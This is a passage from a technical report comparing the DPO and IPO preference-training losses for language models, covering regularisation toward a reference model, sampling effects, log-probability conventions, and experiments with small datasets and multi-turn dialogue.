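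The largest experiment had 1,000 options and 1,000 random comparisons, with people indifferent between all options, so the right answer was the uniform reference. Each option appeared in two comparisons on average, so by chance roughly 230 options would only lose and about as many would only win. At small τ both methods moved far from the uniform distribution. Raising τ brought IPO close to it, but DPO still pushed the probabilities of some options towards zero, to as low as e^(−57). In a similar test with 100 options and between 100 and 1,000 comparisons, both methods approached the right answer as the number of comparisons grew, and IPO needed far fewer than DPO to get close.

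These experiments confirm that τ controls the distance from the reference in IPO, and that it has little effect in DPO when the labels look certain. They are weaker evidence that IPO learns better, because in the two largest tests the reference was already the ideal model, so the method that stayed closer to it was bound to do well. Neither test included a badly wrong reference, where staying close to it would have made the results worse.

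### What IPO gains from a fixed target

IPO does not need the Bradley–Terry model, because an average win rate exists for any set of preferences. DPO could not fit the earlier case in which 80 per cent of people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, but IPO needs only the average win rates. Those of A, B and C against an even mix of the three replies are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, so at τ = 0.1 the best model has margins of 2 between neighbouring replies and 4 between A and C. If equal majorities instead prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, all the win rates are equal and the best model is the reference model.

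Reducing each reply to one number still loses information. Tang and colleagues note that any method that maximises a reward has theoretical difficulties when people's preferences do not form an order. Later theoretical work has nevertheless built on IPO because it does not rely on the Bradley–Terry model. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), for example, extends IPO to training under constraints, with guarantees for finite datasets.

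IPO also limits the effect of a wrong label on the best model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a mislabelled pair as having bounded influence under IPO, which is true of the solution. If a dataset contains ten labels for the same two replies and all agree, IPO's best margin at τ = 0.1 is 5, and reversing one label lowers it to 4. With DPO at β = 0.1, reversing one label lowers the best margin from infinity to 22.

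However, the claim does not hold during training. IPO's weight grows in proportion to the distance from the target, so a wrong label on a pair that the model already gets right can cause a large update. If the margin in the direction of the wrong label is −20, IPO's weight is five times its initial value, whereas DPO's weight can at most double.

### What a fixed target costs

When each pair has only one label, IPO sets the same target for a slight preference as for an overwhelming one. GPT-4o might have scored a pair of interventions 9 and 2 at one turn of a dialogue, and another pair 6 and 5 at a different turn. Both pairs would have a target of 5 at τ = 0.1, although the second is much weaker evidence of what helps the group.

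Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, criticises IPO by comparing its target with the margin that would match people's true preferences under the Bradley–Terry model. The two are equal when 62 per cent of people prefer the better reply. IPO exaggerates weaker preferences and damps stronger ones, and Rho considers this damping too conservative for informative pairs. With one label per pair, DPO does not distinguish weak preferences from strong ones either.

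The problem eases when similar pairs recur in the data. If a certain kind of question is preferred to a certain kind of agreement in 60 per cent of dialogues, the model must fit conflicting labels with shared parameters, so it learns a smaller margin. How well this works depends on whether the model represents those dialogues as similar.

Rho's solution is to train a separate reward model, use it to estimate the strength of each preference, and reweight DPO's loss accordingly. This method did better than DPO and IPO at summarising Reddit posts with a seven-billion-parameter model, at every level of sampling randomness tested. Most of the gain came from strengthening the signal from weak preferences. According to Rho's analysis, IPO's uniform target also strengthens that signal, so the experiment does not establish that equal targets caused IPO's lower scores.

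A finite margin also does not limit how far the model moves on other replies. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO controls the ratio between the two replies in a pair but not their individual probabilities. Suppose the reference gives the question about the 9 a probability of 0.2, the easy agreement 0.7 and all other replies 0.1. One model with a margin of exactly 5 gives them 0.88, 0.02 and 0.10, and its KL divergence from the reference is 1.2. Another model could give almost all its probability to the other replies, keep the same margin between the two replies in the pair, and have a divergence close to 2.3. The IPO loss on this pair is zero for both models.

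Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the loss has infinitely many minima if the reference model can produce three replies but the comparisons cover only two of them. Their proof of a unique solution requires the comparisons to cover every reply the reference model can produce, which no dataset of language-model replies does. A model can therefore reach a perfect IPO loss and still show the kind of displacement that Razin and colleagues observed with both DPO and IPO.

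The last drawback appears when τ is small. Hu and colleagues propose that weakening the regularisation should move a model from the reference towards a distribution that reflects the variety in people's preferences. They call this the strong interpolation criterion. IPO's exact solution cannot satisfy it, because as τ approaches zero the reply with the highest win rate gets all the probability. If the reference gives two replies equal probability and people prefer one of them 60 to 40, IPO gives the preferred reply a probability of 0.73 at τ = 0.1 and 0.99995 at τ = 0.01. IPO prevents collapse onto a single reply only while τ is large enough, and a large τ also preserves the reference model's faults.

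### How the choice of comparisons changes the result

Since a reply's reward is its win rate against μ, IPO's solution depends on which replies the developers choose to compare. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study this dependence in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, assuming the preferences are fully known. They use a uniform reference, but their results carry over to other references when expressed as the change in each reply's log-probability.

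They test IPO against three requirements from voting theory. A reply that beats every other in a majority of direct comparisons (a Condorcet winner) should be the most probable. More generally, every member of the Smith set, the smallest group of replies that each beat every reply outside it, should be more probable than every non-member. If majority preferences place all the replies in a consistent order, the probabilities should follow that order.

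Chen and colleagues prove that IPO fails all three under any fixed sampling distribution, meaning one chosen without regard to the preferences. For each such distribution they construct a set of preferences that breaks the requirements. With uniform sampling, their construction gives the following figures:

| | Wins against reply 1 | Wins against reply 2 | Wins against reply 3 | Average win rate | Probability under IPO at τ = 0.1 |
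|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | – | 58% | 58% | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Reply 2 | 42% | – | 92% | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Reply 3 | 42% | 8% | – | 0.33 | 0.04 |

The averages count each reply as winning half its comparisons with itself. Reply 1 narrowly beats both of the others. Reply 2 has a higher average than reply 1 because it beats reply 3 heavily, and IPO makes reply 2 the most probable.

Whether this is a fault depends on what "best" should mean. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) calls the average win rate the Borda score, after another voting rule, and defends it as the more robust standard when preferences may be circular, since a Condorcet winner may not exist. The example also gives no reason to prefer DPO, which ranks these three replies in the same order as IPO when every pair is compared equally often.

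Sampling the strong replies more often for comparison can fix some of these failures. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever a Condorcet winner exists, some sampling distribution makes it the most probable reply, and that a suitable distribution can also rank every reply in the Smith set above the rest. If 80 per cent of the sampled replies are reply 1 and 10 per cent are each of the others, the average win rates become 0.52, 0.48 and 0.39, and reply 1 ranks first.

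However, the developer must already know roughly which replies are best. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating this from earlier comparisons, and they argue that well-trained models tend to produce better replies more often anyway. This argument is less reassuring when the reference model is weak, because if the model seldom asks the useful question, that question will seldom appear among the replies being compared.

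No sampling distribution can guarantee the third requirement. The paper constructs an example in which the majority preferences form a consistent order, but IPO cannot reproduce that order under any sampling distribution that includes every reply. In other examples, changing the distribution can move the best reply to any position in IPO's ranking except last.

These failures disappear if preferences satisfy strong transitivity, which means that if reply A is preferred to B and B to C, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The table violates this condition because reply 1 beats reply 3 less often than reply 2 does. Chen and colleagues prove that when the condition holds, IPO preserves the order under every sampling distribution. Bradley–Terry preferences always satisfy it. IPO does not require the Bradley–Terry model, but the guarantee of a correct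 ranking depends on preferences having a similar structure.

Even when sampling doesn't change how the replies rank, it affects how far the model moves. Suppose reply 1 beats reply 2 in 70 per cent of comparisons and both beat a poor reply 3 in 99 per cent. If 90 per cent of the sampled replies are the poor one and the other two make up equal shares of the rest, the win rates of the two good replies differ by only 0.02, and the best margin between them at τ = 0.1 is 0.2. If the poor reply makes up only 10 per cent of the sample, the difference is 0.18 and the margin is 1.8. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, under strong transitivity and a further condition on the preferences, sampling good replies more often widens the gaps between them. They find a similar effect in DPO, and it can build up when developers train in repeated rounds on the model's own replies. Two models trained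 with IPO using the same τ and the same reference model can therefore end up at different distances from that reference because their developers compared different replies.

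## What keeps a trained model near its reference

Two developers who use the same loss, coefficient and preference pairs can end up with models at different distances from the reference. The coefficient β or τ sets the margin at which the loss would be lowest. How close a run comes to that margin depends on the number of updates, their size and the parameters they change. Different software may also measure the margin in different units. Neither loss directly limits changes in the probability of replies outside the dataset.

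### Updates, learning rates and adapters

Training moves the model away from the reference in small steps, so a short run stays close whatever its coefficient. *(N,K)-Puzzle*, for example, made two passes over 86,000 preference pairs in batches of 128, or about 1,340 updates, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so one update seldom moves a parameter by much more than the learning rate. Over 1,340 updates, a parameter could move by roughly 0.0007 at most. If the margins are still far below their targets when such a run ends, a somewhat different target would have changed little.

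Adam cancels most of any constant factor in the loss, so the learning rate largely determines how fast the model moves. IPO's initial gradient weight is 10 at τ = 0.1 and DPO's is 0.05 at β = 0.1, but this does not make IPO move the model 200 times as fast. The coefficients τ and β have more influence on which pairs dominate an update and on when their gradients shrink or reverse.

In August 2026, *DPO Trainer*, a guide for Hugging Face's open-source training library TRL, listed a default learning rate of 10⁻⁶ that falls linearly to zero, three passes through the data and a beta of 0.1. For low-rank adapters, it suggests a learning rate about ten times as high.

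A low-rank adapter leaves the original weights frozen and learns a correction to them, usually written as the product BA of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. The low rank restricts the directions in which the weights can change, but not the size of the change, since the entries of B and A can grow. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) used DPO with adapters to train models to summarise Reddit posts, and measured KL divergences above 40 even though they made only one pass through the data. Using adapters therefore doesn't guarantee that a model stays close to its reference.

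Early stopping ends a run before the loss on the training pairs has reached its minimum. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) kept the version of each model with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. Zephyr, an earlier DPO-trained model, was the final version after three passes, although it was overfitting. Both runs used β = 0.1 and started from the same SFT model. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own, the model stopped earlier scored 14.0, slightly above Zephyr's 13.4. A low loss on held-out pairs shows that the margins on those pairs are good, but it doesn't show that the model is still near its reference.

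Lambert says in *Lecture 6* that DPO appeared in May 2023, but that researchers needed until about that autumn to find the data and settings that made it work well. Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, a newsletter article from that period, describes the right learning rate as necessary for scaling DPO up. A comparison of two methods at the same learning rate may therefore partly measure which method that rate suits better.

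### Summed and averaged log-probabilities

The derivations of DPO and IPO sum the log-probabilities of a reply's tokens, but some software averages them instead. According to an older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the library averaged log-probabilities over the reply for IPO and summed them for DPO. One argument, beta, set the coefficient for both.

Suppose both replies in a pair have 200 tokens and beta is 0.1, so IPO's target is 5. If log-probabilities are summed over tokens, the model reaches the target when the log-probability per token rises by an average of only 0.0125 in the preferred reply and falls by the same amount in the rejected one. If they are averaged, the corresponding change is 2.5 per token, and the total margin is 1,000.

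The table shows how strongly each loss pushes on the two replies' total log-probabilities at different points in training. A negative weight reduces the margin.

| Total margin | DPO, summed | IPO, summed | IPO, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 10 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.012 | −30 | 0.049 |
| 50 | 0.0007 | −90 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | −1,990 | 0 |

With averaging, IPO starts with the same weight as DPO but keeps nearly all of it long after DPO's has shrunk. An IPO-trained model could therefore move further from its reference than a DPO-trained one at the same beta, the opposite of what the two derivations suggest.

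An average margin of 5 is also hard to reach. A token's log-probability cannot rise above zero, so if the reference gives the tokens of the preferred reply an average log-probability of −1, they can gain at most 1 on average. The tokens of the rejected reply would then have to lose at least 4 on average, which means dividing their probabilities by about 55. Most runs would end well before that, so the target would restrain them very little. To restore a total margin of 5 on these replies, a developer would have to set τ to 20.

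Averaging also makes the limit on the total margin depend on reply length. The same average target allows a total margin of 1,000 for two 200-token replies but 100 for two 20-token replies. In a dialogue, the model could therefore move much further from its reference on long explanations than on short questions.

Users cannot always easily tell which convention applies. Hugging Face's August 2026 guide defines beta for IPO as the τ of the original paper and does not mention averaging, so users have to check the code of the version they run. The same guide lists a length-normalised form of DPO as a separate option. PyTorch's 2024 documentation for a second library also gives a single beta, with a default of 0.1, for both losses. The loss function in that library receives log-probabilities computed elsewhere in the program, so users cannot tell from its definition alone whether they are averaged.

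The main reason to average over tokens is that a long reply can otherwise dominate an update just because it has more of them. The theoretical case is less settled. *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning* (2024) derives length normalisation from reinforcement learning, but its author admits to working backwards from the desired result and says other algorithms may suit the same setting equally well or better.

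The choice of convention also matters for interpreting Hugging Face's comparison of DPO, IPO and KTO, a method that can learn from single replies marked desirable or undesirable. The project's description, *Comparing Preference Alignment Algorithms*, lists ten values of beta (0.01, and 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1) for each method on two models, for a total of 60 runs with a fixed learning rate. The researchers included 0.01 because they had found that such a small value worked well in some configurations.

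Tuning beta separately for each method is much fairer than giving all of them the same value, but the grid may still not cover comparable distances from the reference. IPO's target runs from 50 down to 0.56 across these values. If the target applies to per-token averages, the strictest setting still allows a total margin of 111 on two 200-token replies, about 22 times what summed IPO allows at τ = 0.1. In that case, all ten runs could be weakly regularised, and similar scores across beta would not show that IPO is insensitive to regularisation.

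### Replies outside the preference data

Even with the right units, a margin describes only the two replies in a pair, so a model trained with DPO or IPO can have the right margins while probability moves to replies outside the data.

Song and colleagues show how serious this can be with an example that has three possible replies. The reference gives some probability to the first two and none to the third, and so does the exact solution of the regularised objective. A model can instead move the same small fraction of probability from each of the first two to the third. Its margins stay exactly right, and the rewards that DPO infers from its probabilities are wrong by only a small constant. But its KL divergence from the reference is infinite, because it sometimes produces a reply that the reference never produces.

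In the card task, for example, the best model at β = 0.5 gave the question about the 9 a probability of 0.65 and the easy agreement 0.35. Multiplying both probabilities by 0.905 leaves the margin between their inferred rewards unchanged and lowers each reward by only 0.05, but it frees 9.5 per cent of the probability for a third reply.

Real language models give some replies a probability close to zero, but not exactly zero. Suppose the third reply is a garbled string of 50 tokens, and the reference gives each token an average probability of 0.135. The reply's total probability is then about e^(−100). Moving the 9.5 per cent of probability to this reply raises the KL divergence from 0.47 to about 9.6, but DPO's loss on the pair stays the same.

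Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail in this way even when its inferred rewards are almost right on the reference model's replies. They prove the same for IPO under the stronger assumption that training has found the lowest possible loss on the data. In both cases, the original objective can fall to minus infinity. The proofs show that such solutions exist, but they don't show that training usually finds them.

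A condition called global coverage rules them out. It requires the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) to stay below some constant C for every reply and every model that training might produce. Under this condition, Song and colleagues bound DPO's shortfall from the best model by a multiple of C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the inferred rewards. To cover the model that gives the garbled reply above, C would have to be at least about e^(98), so the guarantee has little practical value for open-ended text.

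RLHF does better in theory because it samples from the model during training and penalises the KL divergence directly. If rewards lie between −R and R, the best model cannot gain more than 2R in average reward over the reference. Since it must also score at least as well as the reference on the whole objective, its KL penalty cannot exceed that gain, which gives

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R/β

With rewards between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on the log-ratio between the trained model's probability for a reply and the reference's is 20. DPO does not limit this log-ratio for replies outside the data.

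Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), proposed by Song and colleagues, adds the missing KL penalty to DPO. At each update, it computes DPO's loss on recorded pairs and also has the model write new replies to some of the prompts. It compares each new reply's log-probability under the trained model with that under the reference, and lowers the probability of replies that have become much more likely. The new replies need no preference labels, so HyPO doesn't need a separate reward model, but it has to generate text during training.

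They tested it on the Reddit summaries, with two sizes of the open model Pythia and GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model and method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B, HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B, DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B, HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a divergence of 69 means that the larger DPO-trained model gave the tokens of its own summaries, on geometric average, at least 3.7 times the probability the reference gave them. When the researchers extended training to five passes, HyPO also limited the further drift better than DPO did. They didn't measure IPO, so we can't tell from these results whether IPO's finite target keeps the true KL divergence lower in practice.

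A second experiment by Song and colleagues is a little more relevant to dialogue. They used DPO and HyPO to train the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on general chat data, then tested the models on MT-Bench, where each question has a follow-up. DPO lowered the average score from 8.31 to 8.08 on the first turn and from 7.89 to 7.41 on the second. HyPO raised the first-turn score to 8.43 and lowered the second-turn score only to 7.75. Both methods improved results on AlpacaEval 2, which has only one turn.

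Here the extra pull towards the reference helped on the later turn. Interconnects warns that small differences on MT-Bench are often noise, and answering one follow-up question is very different from working with a group over fifteen turns. The reference was also a capable chat model, so the result doesn't contradict the idea that a weak reference could limit the trained model.

Moving outside the data is not always harmful. If both replies in every pair are mediocre, the best reply lies outside the dataset, and to reach it the model may have to make both recorded replies less likely. Song and colleagues show with a simple linear model that DPO can do this when the replies share parameters, so that comparing two of them tells us about a third. Without shared parameters, DPO can raise the probability of a worse reply instead. A large KL divergence is therefore a reason to inspect what the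 model now writes, but does not by itself show that training has failed.

### Experiments that varied the coefficient

The sweeps described here date from 2024 and used models with at most seven billion parameters. They show how performance can change with the coefficient, but the best values they found are not recommendations for 2026 models.

In *(N,K)-Puzzle*, a model with 124 million parameters, trained from scratch, had to combine N numbers by arithmetic to reach a target K, for example to make 24 from 2, 3, 4 and 6. After SFT, it solved 43.5 per cent of new puzzles of familiar types but only 8.8 per cent of those of unfamiliar types. Each preference pair matched a correct solution from the SFT data with one of the model's own wrong answers.

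DPO needed a larger β to train stably and avoid overfitting on familiar puzzle types. Even at its best β, it did no better than the SFT model on unfamiliar types. IPO's results changed little across the β values the researchers tried, and they report that it beat the SFT model on both familiar and unfamiliar types. But they conclude in a caption that neither method improved generalisation, so any gain on unfamiliar types was probably small.

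The paper attributes IPO's stability to its stronger regularisation, but the runs may have been too short for the target to matter. Measuring the final margins could distinguish between these explanations.

The same researchers also tried PPO, the most common reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, with a learned reward model. A strong KL penalty prevented the model from learning and a weak one allowed its performance to fall, so they replaced the penalty with a rule that restricted the model to tokens to which the reference assigned high probability.

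*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* compares DPO with IPO, and its results seem to confirm that IPO stays closer to the reference. The researchers applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to Mistral 7B on the preferred replies in HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with human preference labels, then trained it with DPO or IPO for one pass over the preference pairs. Average accuracy across a set of standard benchmarks was 0.583 after SFT, 0.591 after IPO and 0.620 after DPO. On several benchmarks, the IPO-trained model scored within 0.002 of the SFT model.

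The second experiment makes that interpretation less certain. This time the SFT data included mathematics problems, which the preference pairs did not cover. The researchers also tested their own method, maximum preference optimisation (MPO), which drops the reference model and keeps training on the SFT data alongside the pairs.

| Test | After SFT | DPO | IPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.648 | 0.589 | 0.585 | 0.671 |
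| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.170 | 0.129 | 0.122 | 0.160 |
| TruthfulQA, first score | 0.312 | 0.351 | 0.327 | 0.342 |
| TruthfulQA, second score | 0.452 | 0.491 | 0.462 | 0.485 |

IPO gained less than DPO on TruthfulQA, which is closer to the preference data, and lost slightly more on mathematics. If IPO had simply kept the model nearer its reference, the model should have lost less on mathematics. In a similar experiment, IPO did lose less than DPO on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The paper does not give β or τ, so neither experiment compares the methods at a known strength of regularisation. MPO's better results in mathematics probably come from continued training on mathematics problems, which the paper acknowledges could cause overfitting to the SFT data.

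Liu and colleagues ran the most detailed sweep, varying β in DPO on 64,000 pairs. They started from two SFT models, one based on Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2, based on Llama 2 7B. The table gives each model's AlpacaEval 2 score and the share of held-out pairs in which it assigned a higher probability to the better reply than to the worse one.

| β | Mistral, score | Mistral, pairs ranked correctly | Tulu 2, score | Tulu 2, pairs ranked correctly |
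|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | broke down | 68.0% |

The best values of β were 0.01 and 0.02, well below the 0.1 that the developers of Zephyr and Tulu 2 used, which was still Hugging Face's default in August 2026. At 0.1, both models ranked fewer than half the pairs correctly, so for many pairs they kept the reference's ranking. This is the clearest evidence in these sweeps that strong KL regularisation towards a mediocre reference can limit a DPO-trained model, although it comes from single replies to instructions.

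The range between too much regularisation and too little was narrow. For Tulu 2, halving β from 0.02 to 0.01 lowered the score from its best value to below the SFT model's. Ranking accuracy on the preference pairs kept rising even when the model could no longer write usable text, so a developer who monitors only that accuracy could miss the collapse.

Liu and colleagues traced part of the problem to individual tokens. With a small β, the probabilities of a few tokens moved extremely far from the reference, while most changed much less. Among common tokens, the end-of-reply marker lost the most probability, so models trained with a smaller β generally wrote longer answers. The best Mistral model's answers were about 75 per cent longer than the SFT model's. In a group dialogue, this marker also determines when the model's partners can respond, so a change that has little effect on a benchmark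 of single answers could matter more.

Removing the reference did not help. Liu and colleagues trained the Mistral model on its own log-probabilities instead of log-ratios. Its best score was 12.84, compared with 16.25 for DPO, and its answers were more than three times as long as the SFT model's.

Between these extremes, a developer can keep the reference but give it less influence. Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, points out that DPO applies one coefficient to both models' log-odds and proposes a separate coefficient, γ, for the reference. If a share p of people prefer the better reply, the lowest loss then occurs at

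log-odds under the trained model = log( p/(1 − p) )/β + (γ/β) × log-odds under the reference

Setting γ equal to β gives ordinary DPO, and setting γ to zero removes the reference. Suppose the only two replies are the question about the 9 and the easy agreement. 60 per cent of people prefer the question, but the reference asks it only 20 per cent of the time. At β = 0.5, the trained model would ask the question 36 per cent of the time with γ = 0.5, 53 per cent with γ = 0.25 and 69 per cent with γ = 0. Cho separates the two coefficients because a reference model can be too confident or not confident enough, and a single coefficient cannot correct for that.

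### Using a stronger model as the reference

DPO's reference can be a different model from the one training starts from. Liu and colleagues also trained the same two SFT models with a more capable reference, either Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which scored 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2, or Llama 3 70B Instruct, which scored 34.40. The margin is then not zero at the start, and a large β pulls the trained model towards the stronger model's preferences instead of keeping it near its starting point.

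| Model in training | Reference | Best score | Best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | itself | 16.25 | 0.01 |
| Mistral SFT | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.25 | 1 |
| Mistral SFT | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 15.37 | 0.01 |
| Tulu 2 | itself | 10.46 | 0.02 |
| Tulu 2 | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 7.85 | 1 |
| Tulu 2 | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 11.17 | 1 |

With a suitable stronger reference, the best β was 50 to 100 times as large as with the SFT model as the reference. The best regularisation strength therefore depends on how good the reference is. The Mistral model ended almost level with its stronger reference, which suggests that much of its gain came from learning to resemble that reference.

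A stronger reference did not always help. With the Mistral reference, Tulu 2 finished below its starting score of 8.50 at every β, and it broke down when β was 0.1 or lower. The Llama reference was by far the strongest model, yet the Mistral model did worse with it than with its own SFT reference. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two models need to be similar, since each did best with a reference from its own family, but four combinations are not enough to establish this. They propose that KL divergence might measure this similarity, but warn that estimates of it vary widely because there are so many possible replies to sample.

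## What changes when there are few preference pairs

The experiments with different β values and stronger references used 64,000 preference pairs. Developers who want to train a model on multi-turn dialogue usually have fewer. *Preference Packing* (2026) used three public datasets with between 5,700 and 12,700 pairs. Only one consisted of multi-turn conversations, and according to the paper, few open datasets of that kind exist. By contrast, *Tulu 3* (2024) describes an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 271,000 pairs.

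A small dataset makes preferences look more certain than they are, which can push the trained model too far from the reference model. It also provides fewer updates per pass, which can leave the trained model too close to the reference, and it leaves out most of the situations the trained model will encounter.

### Labels that look more certain than they are

When all the labels for a choice agree, DPO's best margin is infinite and IPO's is 1/(2τ). Even in large datasets, most pairs have only one label, so the number of similar choices matters. Suppose one pair in 100 concerns a group that has settled on cards U and 8 too early, and 80 per cent of people would want the model to ask about the 9. A dataset of 60,000 pairs contains about 600 such choices, with about 120 labels in favour of agreeing with the group. If the model represents these dialogues as similar, the conflicting labels limit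 its margin. A dataset of 500 pairs contains only about five such choices, and there is a 33 per cent chance that all five labels favour the question.

With three labels, that chance is 51 per cent. The table shows the best margins for each result, assuming there are only two possible replies and β = τ = 0.1. If the developers knew the true rate of 80 per cent, the best margins would be 13.9 for DPO and 3 for IPO.

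| Labels favouring the question | Chance of this result | DPO's best margin | IPO's best margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 51% | infinite | 5 |
| 2 of 3 | 38% | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| 1 of 3 | 10% | −6.9 | −1.7 |
| 0 of 3 | 1% | minus infinity | −5 |

IPO's best margins average exactly 3 over these results, because its target margin is proportional to the preferred response's share of the labels minus one half. DPO's best margins have no finite average. This favours IPO when labels are scarce, although three unanimous labels still give IPO a target margin of 5 instead of 3.

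The same reasoning supports a stronger KL penalty for small datasets, because a reward estimated from fewer comparisons is likely to contain more of the errors that the penalty is meant to limit.

### Fewer updates in each pass

With a batch size of 32, one pass over 500 pairs gives about 16 updates, and one pass over 60,000 pairs gives 1,875. With Hugging Face's default of three passes and a learning rate that falls from 10⁻⁶ to zero, Adam can move each parameter by roughly 0.00002 on the small dataset and 0.003 on the large one. Small changes to billions of parameters can still alter a model's replies, but a model trained on 500 pairs may stay close to its reference model whichever loss the developers chose.

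DPO and IPO also behave almost identically in a very short run. At a margin of zero, where training starts, each loss gives every pair the same weight, and Adam largely cancels the difference in scale between the two losses. At β = τ = 0.1 and a margin of 1, DPO still gives a pair 95 per cent of its initial weight, and IPO gives it 80 per cent.

A developer could make up for the missing updates by repeating the data, but 500 pairs would need 120 passes to match the number of updates in one pass over 60,000. Feng and Yang (2026) show how such repetition can affect a model in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*. They used supervised training to teach GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, to judge whether two questions have the same meaning.

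| Examples | Passes | Updates (approximate) | Training loss | Held-out loss | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,830 | 40 | 900 | 0.033 | 0.770 | 78.7% |
| 28,300 | 15 | 3,300 | 0.123 | 0.403 | 83.9% |
| 283,000 | 8 | 17,700 | 0.200 | 0.280 | 88.7% |

The model trained on the smallest dataset received the fewest updates but still overfitted the most. In two other runs with about 4,400 updates each, two passes over 283,000 examples gave an accuracy of 86.8 per cent, while 20 passes over 28,300 gave about 83.9 per cent, so extra passes did not make up for having fewer examples. These runs did not use preference pairs, but DPO has even more room to overfit when it repeats a small dataset, because a larger margin always lowers its loss on a pair that has only one label.

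### Dialogue states outside the data

If researchers collect one pair per turn from ten-turn dialogues, 500 pairs come from only 50 dialogues, and pairs from the same dialogue share much of their context. In the card task, each person can choose any of 16 combinations of the four cards, so a group of three can be in any of 4,096 states, even before counting their reasons. Many of these states are rare or equivalent, but 50 dialogues will still miss many that a new group could reach.

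In conversation states that no preference pair covers, the model may keep behaving like the reference model, or training may change its behaviour in untested ways. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that the various preference methods would in theory find the same best model, but only with full data coverage and unlimited computation. A small dataset provides poor coverage however long developers train the model.

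*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) provides a multi-turn example. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct multiple-choice questions, then spent three turns arguing for a wrong answer if it had answered correctly, or for the right answer if it hadn't. They used DPO with β = 0.1 to train the model on two kinds of dataset. One rewarded only resistance to misleading arguments, and the other also rewarded accepting valid corrections. The table gives results on MMLU-Pro, a test of professional and academic knowledge.

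| Training data | Pairs | Abandoned a right answer | Accepted a valid correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| Resistance only | 5,404 | 72.1% | 92.3% |
| Resistance only | 10,764 | 24.2% | 50.2% |
| Resistance only | 25,610 | 6.6% | 14.4% |
| Resistance and acceptance | 10,234 | 84.3% | 96.5% |
| Resistance and acceptance | 20,382 | 80.0% | 94.2% |
| Resistance and acceptance | 48,332 | 73.5% | 89.4% |

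More pairs of the first kind made the model stubborn even towards partners who were right. At about 10,000 pairs, the two datasets produced very different models, although β, the learning rate and the number of updates were nearly the same. What the pairs covered mattered more than their number. Each run made one pass over its dataset, so larger datasets also brought more updates, and the table does not separate the effect of more pairs from the effect of more updates.

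Training on the second kind of dataset did not teach the model to tell good arguments from bad ones on these questions, perhaps because it initially answered only 37 per cent of them correctly. On safety questions, 72 per cent of which it initially answered correctly, training on 10,234 mixed pairs reduced the share of correct answers it abandoned from 94.2 to 24.6 per cent and raised the share of valid corrections it accepted from 71.7 to 86.4 per cent.

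Gaps in coverage can also damage skills that seem unrelated to the preference data. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), which introduced Tulu 2, found that DPO sharply reduced performance on TydiQA, a multilingual test, and suggested adding multilingual data to both supervised and preference training.

### Telling too little movement from too much

Having few preference pairs is the usual argument for stronger regularisation, but it can also mean that the model hardly changes during training. With 500 pairs, three passes and a low learning rate, the main problem is probably too few updates, and stronger regularisation would not help. After 100 passes over the same pairs, memorisation is the larger danger, and IPO's finite target or stopping earlier becomes useful.

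Developers can distinguish these cases by comparing the average margin on training pairs with the average on held-out pairs. The values below are illustrative and assume β = τ = 0.1 and summed log-probabilities.

| Training margin | Held-out margin | Likely explanation | Change to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Too few updates, or updates that are too small | More passes or a higher learning rate |
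| 5, with IPO | 5 | IPO has reached its target | A smaller τ, if the model is still too close to the reference |
| 40, with DPO | 2 | The model has memorised its training pairs | An earlier stop, stronger regularisation or more dialogues |
| 15, with DPO | 14 | The preferences carry over to similar dialogues | Tests on new kinds of dialogue |

Even in the last case, the model may behave poorly in states that neither set of pairs contains, so developers also have to have it carry out whole dialogues.

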